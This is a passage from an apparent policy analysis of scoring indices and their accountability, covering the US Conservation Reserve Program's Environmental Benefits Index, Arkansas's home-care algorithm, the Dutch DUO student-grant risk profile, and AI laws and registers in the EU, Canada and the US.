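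Barr's warning still matters, because a bank with the exact formula can game the score much more precisely than one with a rough guess. Publication also lets outsiders find loans whose losses the models underestimate. But outsiders have less to gain than the banks, and reading the models takes a lot of expertise, so a regulator can't rely on them to find every weakness. It would have to look for weaknesses itself, for example by checking each year whether banks are buying more of the assets on which its models predict the smallest losses.

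An agency can also publish its formula but keep the timing of its measurements secret. If the Basel Committee picked a date at random after the year had ended and asked banks for that day's figures, a bank would not know when to shrink its balance sheet, and the committee's staff could not leak the date in advance. Restaurant inspectors do much the same when they arrive unannounced.

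## Auction scoring and what bidders are told

In a scoring auction, a government ranks bids by points for price and quality. It usually wants sellers to study the formula, because they can tell from the points what it wants to buy. A regulator, by contrast, worries that firms will study its formula to look safer than they are.

A bidder who knows the points can treat them like prices. Suppose a farmer offers conservation work of quality q for a yearly rent r, and the work costs the farmer c(q) a year. The farmer's expected profit is

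(r − c(q)) × P(S(q, r))

where S is the bid's score and P is the chance that a bid with that score will win. Whatever score the farmer aims for, it pays to reach it as cheaply as possible. If better plants would add 30 points for $5 an acre, and it would take a rent cut of $12 to add the same 30, the farmer will choose better plants. The points therefore influence what people offer as well as how the buyer ranks the offers, and a badly chosen number distorts both.

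### The Environmental Benefits Index

Under Conservation Reserve Program contracts, farmers grow grass, trees or wildlife habitat instead of crops for 10 to 15 years. In the general sign-ups, they compete nationally on the Environmental Benefits Index, which the Farm Service Agency, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), calculates for each offer. Bidders have been able to read about the scoring since at least 1997, when a USDA fact sheet for them, *Environmental Benefits Index*, described environmental factors plus a cost factor.

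The current points appear in GAO's *Conservation Reserve Program* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress:

| Factor | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 0 to 100 | Plant cover (up to 50), extra habitat (up to 20), location in a wildlife priority zone (30) |
| Water quality | 0 to 100 | Location in a water quality zone (30), protection of groundwater (up to 25) and of surface water (up to 45) |
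| Soil erosion | 0 to 100 | How easily wind or water erodes the land |
| Enduring benefits | 0 to 50 | How likely the planting is to outlast the contract |
| Air quality | 3 to 45 | Less windblown dust near people (up to 25), location in an air quality zone (10), carbon storage (3 to 10) |
| Cost | 0 to 150 | Low rent per acre (up to 125), rent below the maximum for that land (up to 25) |

The maximum score is 545 points, including 395 for environmental benefits. Computer models supply some of the points for erosion, water and air. Officials set the rest by professional judgement. State committees propose the zones. Committee members are mainly farmers and ranchers whom members of Congress nominate and the Secretary of Agriculture selects.

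The agency calculates a maximum rent for each piece of land from the average rent in the county and the productivity of the soil. In a county where land rents for $100 an acre, soil half as productive again as the average has a maximum of $150, before some further adjustments. No general contract could pay more than $240 an acre as of 2023. The main part of the cost score is

125 × (1 − rent / 240)

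A farmer who bids below the maximum for the land also earns 2 points for each percent below it, up to 10 percent, and 1 point for each further percent, up to 15.

Before the index, the programme selected land by erosion alone. GAO cites a USDA estimate that switching to the index might have raised the programme's benefits for freshwater recreation, wildlife viewing and pheasant hunting from $459 million to $828 million a year. The estimate supports choosing land on several criteria, but it can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from telling farmers about the points.

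### One offer in four versions

Suppose a farmer offers 60 acres with a maximum rent of $100. The land has an erodibility rating of 12, which earns 37 points. It scores 25 for water quality and 8 for windblown dust, and it lies in a wildlife priority zone. The farmer first proposes a mix of two native grasses and a wildflower at the maximum rent.

According to the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program (CRP)* (2025), a fact sheet for bidders, that mix earns 20 points for cover. A mix of at least five species, including three or more native grasses and a shrub, legume or wildflower, earns 50. The farmer gets the 30 points for the priority zone only if the cover scores at least 40, so switching to the richer mix adds 60 points in all.

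| | Simple mix, $100 | Simple mix, $90 | Richer mix, $100 | Richer mix, $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Water quality | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Soil erosion | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Enduring benefits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Air quality | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Cost | 72.9 | 98.1 | 72.9 | 98.1 |
| **Total** | **165.9** | **191.1** | **225.9** | **251.1** |

If five rival offers scored 180, 200, 220, 240 and 260, an offer of the simple mix at full rent would rank last of six. Cutting the rent by 10 percent would move the offer up to fifth, planting the richer mix at full rent would move it to third, and doing both would move it to second. To gain 60 points from rent alone, the farmer would have to cut it to about $33 an acre. The fact sheet accordingly calls the choice of cover the most important decision a producer makes.

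It also advises farmers to divide their fields and offer only the most sensitive parts. If half of the 60 acres had an erodibility rating of 15 and the other half a rating of 9, the average would be 12, which scores 37 points. The steeper half alone would score 67. The programme would get fewer acres, but they would be the ones that most need protecting.

Rival bidders can read the same fact sheet. If all six farmers planted richer seed mixes and gained 60 points each, their ranking would stay the same, but all six fields would have better habitat. This is the best argument for publishing points in an auction. It doesn't apply to a firm that improves its score just by moving a thermometer.

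### A cut-off that moves

The Secretary of Agriculture sets a new cut-off for each sign-up. It ranged from 242 to 259 between 1997 and 2004, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse. It fell to 200 in 2006 and from then through 2021 exceeded 210 only twice, reaching 221 in 2012 and 292 in 2016. In 2021 it was 165 in 14 states and 175 elsewhere, and USDA accepted 93 percent of the acres farmers offered, compared with 22 percent in 2016.

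On these figures the simple mix at full rent would have won a contract in 2021 in 14 states and lost everywhere else. The richer mix at full rent, with its 226 points, would have lost in every sign-up from 1997 to 2004, won in 2012, lost in 2016 and won in 2021. (The comparison is rough because the scoring has changed a little. For example, the agency has raised the $240 figure in the cost formula four times since 1997, which gives more points to any given rent.)

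The movement mostly reflects how much land the government wants. Congress was lowering the programme's acreage limit around 2016. In 2021 the Biden administration hoped to enrol at least 4 million acres to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Zach Ducheneaux, who ran the Farm Service Agency, told Agri-Pulse that it had to "reach a little further down" to accommodate more producers. He also pointed out that much of the most vulnerable land was entering through continuous sign-ups, in which farmers usually don't compete.

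A low cut-off weakens the incentive to score higher. A farmer who expects to need 175 points and already has 180 has little reason to pay for a richer mix of plants, since the best plants can cost substantially more than basic grass. The agency warns bidders that meeting an earlier cut-off guarantees nothing, but after several sign-ups with low cut-offs, the risk of rejection looks small.

Collin Peterson, a former chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, complained to Agri-Pulse that the index had become "so damn complicated" because lobbying groups kept asking USDA to add their own goals. Experts whom GAO interviewed, some of them current or former USDA officials, praised it as simple and transparent. Both descriptions are fair, because a farmer can easily add up the points, but the total combines wildlife, dust, drinking water and rent, so it is hard to tell from a winning score what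 the public has bought.

The 27-million-acre cap limited enrolment again in 2026. Farmers offered nearly 2.5 million acres across the general, grassland and continuous sign-ups, but only 2.2 million were available, according to Iowa Farm Bureau's *USDA Accepts 2.2 Million Acres Through 2026 Conservation Reserve Program Enrollment* (2026). More than 982,000 of the acres offered were already in the programme (Western Livestock Journal's *USDA accepts 2.2 million CRP acres* (2026)). A larger cap looks unlikely, because Congress has not passed a new farm bill and lawmakers want to keep conservation spending level (DTN's *USDA Wraps Up Competitive CRP Signup* (2026)).

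The index now applies to much less land than it once did. General contracts covered 31.6 million acres in 2003. Based on more recent figures from the Farm Service Agency (2026), they now cover about 7.6 million of the programme's 26.2 million acres. Grassland, which has a separate index and can usually still be grazed, should make up more than 40 percent of the programme after this year's enrolment, according to Newsroom America's *USDA Announces $1.8 Billion in 2026 Conservation Program Payments* (2026).

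### Paying for land that farmers would have left alone

The index scores the benefits of conserving a field as if the farmer would otherwise have planted crops on it. In *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, Aspelund and Russo (2024) tested this assumption by linking bids to satellite images of the land. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares offers just above the cut-off score with offers just below it. Because these offers are nearly alike, any later difference in land use should come from the contract.

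Winners switched land from crops to grass and natural vegetation, but by much less than the contracts required. Only about one in four marginal winners changed their land use because of the contract. The rest would have conserved the land anyway, so the programme took about 25 acres out of farming for every 100 it rented at the margin.

The estimate applies to offers near the cut-off and may not hold for offers with much higher scores. A measure of whether land is in crops may also miss some benefits. For example, a farmer who would have let a field go to weeds might plant five native species under contract, which is better for birds even though the field would be out of crops either way.

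Aspelund and Russo then looked at rejected bidders, because the images show what they did with their land without a contract. Those who had asked for lower rents were more likely to conserve it anyway. This makes sense, because a farmer gives up little by not planting poor soil. But the index favours these farmers. A bid at the maximum rent gets 109 cost points if that maximum is $30 an acre, and 21 if it is $200.

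Based on a model of bidders' costs, the present auction produces an estimated $126 million of net benefits each time it is held, about 15 percent of what an ideal allocation would achieve. In the model, adjusting the scoring for the likelihood that an owner would otherwise plant crops added $284 million, but switching to a textbook design that would be efficient if every winner changed their behaviour reduced the benefits. These estimates depend on the model and on the value assigned to environmental benefits, so they are less certain than the one-in-four result, which comes from comparing what landowners did.

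The agency could still publish such an adjustment as points. Soil productivity helps to predict which owners would otherwise farm their land, so the agency could give points for good soil. Farmers could easily understand that rule but might find it perverse, since a conservation programme would favour the land that grows the best maize.

Giving points for recent planting would also be risky, because farmers could earn them by ploughing. The existing eligibility rule avoids this by requiring the owner to have planted crops in four of the six years from 2012 to 2017, which nobody can change now. But Congress has usually updated those years with each farm bill, so an owner who hopes to enrol later has some reason to keep planting.

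### What the auditors recommended

GAO found that the index had barely changed in 20 years, although the officials who designed it had meant to revise it as research improved. The maximum points for each environmental category date from 2003. In 2023 the Farm Service Agency adopted better models of soil erosion, 13 to 20 years after scientists had developed them. Wildlife officials finished new maps of bird habitat for the agency in March 2024, but the agency had not decided whether to use them. Former officials blamed old computer systems and a fear that a new formula would upset Congress, farmers and environmental groups if it moved money between states.

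Several experts recommended dividing an offer's environmental points by its rent instead of adding cost points. GAO compares two offers that each have 300 environmental points, one at $50 an acre and one at $100. Dividing by rent gives the cheaper offer 6 points per dollar and the other 3. The present formula gives them 99 and 73 cost points, for totals of 399 and 373, a gap of only 7 percent. A 2016 study estimated that dividing by rent could have bought substantially more land and environmental benefits for the same money. The agency tried such a ratio in 2022 and 2023 for a small wetlands project in Kansas, Nebraska and Oklahoma.

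Aspelund and Russo's findings complicate this advice. Suppose the owner of the $100 land had a 60 percent chance of planting crops without a contract, and the owner of the $50 land had a 15 percent chance. The expected gain per dollar would be 1.8 points for the expensive land and 0.9 for the cheap land. Dividing by rent would then make the auction worse unless the agency also allowed for what owners would do without a contract.

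GAO made four recommendations to the Farm Service Agency:

1. Bring reliable scientific information into the scoring promptly.
2. Set up regular reviews of the selection methods, and publish the suggestions of outside experts.
3. Act on what the reviews find.
4. Report the programme's environmental benefits every year, for each type of enrolment.

The agency generally agreed with all four. It cautioned that updating the scoring could take considerable time and resources, and that a new farm bill might affect the work. Regular reviews would matter most, because the index has been easy to read for decades and its faults have been published for nearly as long.

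### What to keep from bidders

Publishing the points can also cost the public money. Suppose two farmers would each accept $60 an acre for land with a maximum rent of $100. One field is steep, with an erodibility rating of 20, and earns 99 erosion points. The other has a rating of 9 and earns 25 points. If neither farmer knew how the agency scored erosion, both might bid $75 to be safe. But if the owner of the steep field knows about its 74-point lead, they may be tempted to ask for $100, and the programme would then pay $25 more per acre every year for the same field.

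But without the table, neither farmer would know that five species earn 30 more points than three. A buyer could try to get both advantages by publishing the points for things that bidders can change, such as plants and habitat, and hiding the points for the land itself. However, a farmer could not spot an error in a hidden score. When the agency introduced its new erosion models, it told rejected bidders that they could ask for a re-evaluation if they had lost a contract because of the new model. Few did, according to GAO, but a farmer who had never seen an erosion score would have had little reason to ask. Large landowners could also pay a consultant to estimate their hidden scores, so secrecy would mostly affect small landowners.

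The programme limits excess profit in two other ways. It doesn't set the cut-off until bidding ends, which works only if the cut-off is hard to guess, and it caps the rent, so the owner of the steep field can't get more than $100 however good the score. But five experts told GAO that the caps tend to be low, and three studies, including a 2021 laboratory study by Peter Cramton and colleagues, found that low caps can drive away bidders and leave the rest with little competition. Cramton and colleagues suggested using the agency's own data or the bidding itself to find suitable rents.

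European Union procurement law gives public buyers less freedom to withhold scoring information, because they have to disclose the award criteria and their weights. The reason is that an official who set the weights after opening the bids could choose the winner. For example, offer X has 200 environmental points at a rent of $150, and offer Y has 170 at $90. If rent is worth at most 125 points, and bidding below the cap earns no extra points, Y wins by 248.1 to 246.9. If rent is worth at most 100 points, X wins by 237.5 to 232.5.

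The Conservation Reserve Program doesn't fully meet that standard. According to its 2025 fact sheet, the agency sets the points for rent after enrolment ends, using the actual offers. In practice the maximum has been 125 since 1997, so bidders can make a good guess at the scoring, and adjusting a national formula would be a clumsy way to help one farmer. A town choosing between two builders for a bridge could easily adjust its formula to favour one of them. Setting only the cut-off late is less dangerous, because it changes how many offers win but not their order.

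### When a language model applies the rubric

A buyer can disclose every criterion and weight and still leave bidders unable to work out their scores. The current index mostly avoids this problem for plant cover, because staff can count species and check mixes against an approved list. Suppose the programme instead awarded up to 20 points for a written plan with "clear benefits for local wildlife", and used a language model (a program trained to process and produce text) to read the plans and assign the points.

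Any farmer could read the rubric, but nobody could work out from it why a plan earned 9 points and not 12. If the model scored the same plan ten times and the results ranged from 7 to 13, a farmer who needed 10 would win or lose by chance. The agency could prompt the model to explain the score, but the answer would be another post-hoc explanation, which might sound sensible without matching whatever produced the 9.

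Human graders also disagree, and their stated reasons are not always the real ones. But an appeal panel can question a grader and hold them to a promise to apply the rubric the same way next time. The model's one advantage is that the agency can rerun it on altered versions of a plan. If removing a polite opening paragraph lowers the score by 3 points, the agency learns that the score depends on something the rubric doesn't mention. Farmers with access to a similar model can run the same experiment, and can keep rewriting a plan until its score rises without changing anything they intend to do on the land.

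The agency could reduce these problems by splitting the criterion into narrow questions, such as whether the plan names at least five native species and whether it sets a date for planting them. The model would answer yes or no and quote the sentence it relied on, and ordinary software would add up the points. A farmer could then dispute a single answer by pointing to the text, and staff could settle it in a minute. The test would be cruder, however, because a plan that lists five species would get full marks even if they were a poor choice for that field. The agency would still need someone who knows the local wildlife to decide which species qualify.

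## Accountability: who answers for a score

When a state deletes a false violation from a trucking company's record, nobody has to explain how the violation got there or why the index gives it so much weight. Yet the third premise of the case for published rules is that challenges also make officials answer for the index and for what they do with it.

In 2007 the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct and may face consequences, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Publishing a formula supplies only part of the explanation. If the city posts its kitchen scoring table online, a newspaper can ridicule the double points for pests, but the department can ignore the newspaper. A council committee is a forum in the full sense if it can summon the head of the department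 and cut the department's budget.

It is often unclear who should answer for an index score. One official may have chosen 8°C as a threshold and another the weight for pests, and the head of the department may have set the cut-off at 7 to match the number of inspectors. The restaurant owner meets only the inspector, who chose none of these numbers.

Four of the indices described so far have had quite different forums:

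| Index | Who chose the weights or thresholds | Who questioned them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US truck safety | FMCSA, with experts' help | Congress, the National Academies, trade associations | A simpler scheme that is not yet in force |
| Medicare star ratings | CMS | Courts, at the request of insurers | New ratings |
| Conservation auction | Farm Service Agency | GAO | Recommendations that the agency generally accepted |
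| Hunger classification | The IPC partnership | Its own review committee, Israel, the press | The committee reaffirmed its finding |

A court can force an agency to recalculate a score but, as in the Medicare cases, seldom judges how the score is designed. GAO and the National Academies asked whether the formulas made sense but could only recommend changes.

### Discretion moves to the designers

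In 2002 Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed large Dutch agencies, including the one that handled student grants. Officials used to decide cases after meeting the people concerned. Later they filled in forms on a screen, and eventually the system decided most cases by itself. Discretion had passed from officials to the people who designed the system.

Suppose an inspector finds a fridge at 12°C because the door was left open during a delivery. The inspector could overlook this if there were no scoring table, but under the table the fridge gets 4 points. Whoever wrote the table has in effect decided this case, and thousands of others, without seeing the kitchens.

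This shift can also help accountability, because a table has a date and an author, and a council can question the author once on behalf of every restaurant. But an ordinary appeal doesn't reach the author, and it can correct a recorded temperature but not a weight in the table.

The American lawyer Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automation lets agencies make rules without rulemaking, which requires them to announce a proposal and invite comments. Programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code, and nobody gets a chance to object. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article that the University of Michigan's IHPI reposted, summarises her remedy, "technological due process": people should be able to understand what an automated system does and have a meaningful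 way to challenge it.

A published table of points partly addresses Citron's objection, because an agency can put the table through ordinary rulemaking, as FMCSA did, and anyone can find mistakes in the code by adding up the points by hand. This works only if the agency tells people that the table exists and how it will affect them.

### Answering for a model that nobody can read

In a 2019 defence of complex models, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see inside the government, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to give adequate reasons. They argue that US administrative law mostly requires reasons, and that the government can give them by describing a model's purpose, data and test results.

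In 2021 the public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc argued, in effect, that officials cannot answer for a model's output if they cannot question it. An official who can't see why a model flagged a firm can only repeat that it did. If the body holding the official to account can't see why either, it has no reasoning to examine.

The two positions partly concern different questions. Test results can justify using a model, but they don't explain why a particular firm got a high score. With a hand-written table, the kitchen inspector can explain any score in a minute, but if a court asked for evidence that pests deserve double points, the city would have none. By Coglianese and Lehr's standard, many readable indices would do worse than a well-tested but opaque model.

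Some evidence on what challengers need comes from Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Stewart sorted them by how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained:

| Evidence obtained | Resolved cases | Challenger succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs, and the logic or comparable cases | 51 | 45 |
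| Outputs or overall patterns only | 58 | 56 |
| None | 11 | 1 |

Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects selection, since people with strong evidence are more likely to sue and to keep going. A single researcher coded all the cases, and 48 were still unresolved. But the cases in the middle row matter to the argument for published formulas, because the challengers nearly always won without seeing the formula, by showing what the system did to people. In one case, a US agency found that a company's hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55, and the company settled for $365,000.

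The six failures in the top row all concerned online platforms, which a US law shields from liability for what users post. The challengers had all the evidence they needed, but the court could not legally impose any consequence.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing, eating and taking medicine. For about seventeen years, a state nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they received. Chief Justice Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, describes the system that replaced the nurses' judgement. A nurse still assessed each person, asking 286 questions, but a computer used the answers to assign the person to one of 23 tiers. The state's Department of Human Services had set the hours for each tier, from 6 to 81 a week, and the nurse could not change anyone's tier.

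Seven people with severe disabilities sued. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, had her hours cut from 40 a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare it, and remained in soiled clothes. Bradley Ledgerwood, who needs help with every daily activity, had his cut from 56 to 32. By the claimants' account, the new system cut hours for 47 percent of the people on the programme and raised them for 43 percent, so an average would have hidden most of the harm.

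The department had, in a sense, published the method in August 2015, when it issued a 242-page packet that included the proposed rule, which mentioned the new tiers. But the official notice described only a merger of two programmes and a rise in the rate for personal care from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter hour. In December an official wrote to beneficiaries that they would "continue to receive the same services". That month the department also asked a legislative committee to approve the rule, again without mentioning the tiers. The public and the legislature could both have questioned the change before it took effect, but neither knew about it.

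The court upheld a temporary order against the department in November 2017 because the notice had probably been inadequate. It did not examine whether the tiers made sense. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving automated systems, records that the algorithm reportedly contained errors and that small changes in the answers could change the result drastically. An agency that lets experts comment on a method, or tests it alongside the nurses' decisions for a few months, may find such faults before anyone misses a meal because of them.

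According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the temporary order also stopped reassessments only for the named plaintiffs. In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and a council of legislators approved it the same week. The emergency rule used the same method. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court disagreed and found the emergency rule valid, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). In a separate ruling, also summarised by Justia, the supreme court dismissed the department's appeal against the ban because a new, properly adopted rule had made the appeal pointless.

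As in Clover's suit over the Medicare ratings, the claimants won on procedure, which the agency could repair without changing the design. The ban did give legislators a reason to look at the method. One of them told Arkansas Online that the algorithm had cut his own care hours and that he didn't want other people assessed with it "because it sucks".

Arkansas then switched to another system, which the claimants' lawyers describe in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* as less technically complex but still algorithmic. They say it found 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their hours before they could appeal. They also say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. The lawyers are not neutral, but if they are right, using a simpler formula did not make the department more willing to listen.

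### The Dutch student-grant profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, used a risk score to decide whose address to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the whole formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table based on the student's age and distance from the parental home, with more points for younger students and shorter distances. R₃ adds at most 30 points for certain discrepancies between a student's ages in official records. A total of 60 or more made a student "high risk", and 80 or more "very high".

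A 19-year-old living 8 km from home has an R₂ of 65 and an R₃ of 0. In the lowest vocational levels, this student scores 1.2 × 65 = 78 and is high risk. At university, the same student scores 0.8 × 65 = 52 and is medium risk. The arithmetic is simple and includes nothing about where a student's family comes from.

DUO scored more than 350,000 students in this way and selected nearly 25,000 for home visits. About 10,000 had to repay money or pay a fine. Investigators sometimes stayed only a few minutes, according to critics, and students had to prove that they lived at the address.

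The first public alarm came from journalists in June 2023. Lawyers had noticed that nearly all their clients in these cases had a migration background, and the research group Investico put the share at 97 percent in a sample of court cases. Two members of parliament then questioned the education minister, in an exchange that the parliament published as Kwint, Leijten and Dijkgraaf (2023), *Vragen van de leden Kwint en Leijten*. The minister's answers show how little anyone outside DUO had been able to see:

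- DUO had developed the profile with municipalities and local fraud investigators, and had adjusted it after checks in pilot regions.
- The formula was not yet public, and the national algorithm register, which had opened in December 2022, did not contain it.
- The privacy regulator's predecessor had advised on the original bill, which included statements about the selection model.
- A review that parliament had demanded after an earlier scandal had already covered this algorithm. The minister did not answer the question of why it had then taken journalists to find the problem.

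Publishing the formula would have let readers ask why vocational students received 50% more points than university students. But it would not have shown the effect on students with a migration background, because measuring that required data on students' backgrounds, which DUO did not hold.

Statistics Netherlands later supplied those data as totals for groups of students. Here the simplicity of the index was a real advantage. Four types of education, five age groups and eight distances make only 160 combinations, so the auditors could estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each one without seeing any individual's origins. When Holstege and colleagues sorted the 2014 students into three clusters, using only the profile's own criteria and results, they found the following:

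| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures show unequal suspicion but don't prove that the suspicion was wrong. DUO had determined whether misuse occurred for only 3,179 students, too few for the auditors to compare misuse across the whole population. A commissioned report, Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, called the profile effective and simple. But an index can catch more cheats than a random draw and still contain a criterion that can't be justified. The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that type of education had too weak a statistical link with misuse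 to warrant using it. According to another answer to the Tweede Kamer, the accounting firm PwC had found that several parts of the model lacked any substantive basis and that DUO had maintained the model poorly.

Adjusting such a profile by its own results can make it look better than it is. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 students in each of two groups misuse the grant. If investigators visit half of one group and a tenth of the other, and catch every cheat they visit, they will find 25 in the first and 5 in the second. The first group will then appear to cheat five times as much. Random sampling avoids this, and the minister ordered DUO to use only random samples from June 2023.

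*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* explains that 2011 guidance from US bank supervisors asks banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" by independent staff who have the skill to criticise a model and enough influence to get it changed. DUO's model ran for more than ten years without any such challenge having a visible effect.

### What the Dutch state paid

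After the facts became public, the government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, which means that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. That October, a court in Overijssel threw out the evidence against one student because discriminatory selection had produced it, according to DUO's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The government then decided to reverse every financial penalty based on the profile. The Dutch data protection authority also found the scoring discriminatory and therefore unlawful, the trade magazine Computable reports.

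In April 2026 the education minister accepted that the state was liable for the damage. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister's letter to parliament, sets out payments of €500 for students who only received a visit and €2,000 plus interest for those who were also penalised, who can ask for an individual assessment instead. The government expects to spend €80 million on this, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. Some students who did live with their parents will also be paid, because the evidence against them was also unlawful.

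This meets Bovens's definition of accountability in nearly every respect, because officials explained themselves to parliament, were judged by courts and regulators, and the state is paying compensation. But a student penalised in 2012 may wait 16 years for the decision to be reversed. The letter also leaves the compensation to DUO itself, although former students doubted that it could judge their claims objectively. As a safeguard, the government set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

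### Which AI laws reach a table of points

Both of these systems caused harm without machine learning, yet much of the new law on automated decisions applies only to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain this exclusion further. Many hand-written indices, probably including the kitchen table, therefore fall outside the Act.

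The Dutch profile probably would have too. According to an official summary of the audit, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's gazette, DUO used no self-learning algorithm or artificial intelligence. Holstege and colleagues nonetheless list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling. That is doubtful, and DUO had stopped using the profile before the Act existed. The minister's letter relies instead on the ban on discrimination, data protection law and the right to privacy. These laws apply regardless of how a score is computed, as the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores also illustrates.

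The gap matters most before anything goes wrong, because the AI Act requires documentation, testing and human oversight of high-risk systems in advance, whereas discrimination law usually applies after someone has been harmed and can show it. If one agency writes a table of points by hand and another gets the same table from a computer that learned it from past cases, the Act's requirements may apply only to the second agency, even though only the learned table has evidence behind it. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), a report on the DUO case, calls for strict regulation of algorithmic risk profiling, a term that would cover both tables.

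Canada instead defines the scope of its rules by the part a system plays in a decision about a person. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, and it names rule-based systems among the techniques. The directive therefore covers a simple index if an official relies on it for such a decision.

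The directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether a system affects access to rights or services and whether it uses sensitive personal data. The answers earn weighted points, and the total places the system in one of four levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. Canada thus supervises its scoring systems with a composite index that has the usual weaknesses. The department that wants to use a system completes the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to choose answers that keep the total below the next cut-off.

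Das, Tamura and colleagues studied the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. Although the government had published both the assessment and an outside review, applicants on Reddit were still comparing one another's results to work out the criteria. The documents were written for auditors and did not explain to applicants why they were waiting.

### Canada's public register

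In November 2025 Canada published its first federal register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, and 24 percent of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. The register gives each system's purpose, developer, status and intended results, but has much less information on how staff are trained, how often systems make errors or what officials may do when they disagree with a system.

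One entry describes a tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers. The tool scores and ranks records, drawing on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry does not make clear whether an officer must act on a flag or may ignore it. A stopped traveller would need to know this to find out who made the decision.

Chinook does not appear in the register under that name. Immigration officers have used it since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries, and lawyers have complained that the refusals that follow are generic. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is built on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Many hand-written indices are also kept in spreadsheets, so a register limited to AI will tend to miss them. The Dutch register covers algorithms more broadly, and DUO was preparing to add its systems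 when the scandal broke.

The study examines the register's text, so it can't show how officials use the systems day to day. Das, Tessono and colleagues cite an outside count of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government, which found that only 4 percent had a published government assessment. This is another sign of the gap between the rules and practice, though some of the other tools may not have needed an assessment because they play no part in decisions about individuals.

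Even a complete register may not give the public any rights. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI systems since 2020. In 2024 the government also required them to notify the people affected and let them opt out. It dropped both requirements in April 2025 but kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight. North Carolina's framework directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its superiors can reprimand it, but the person who should have received it cannot use the framework to sue.
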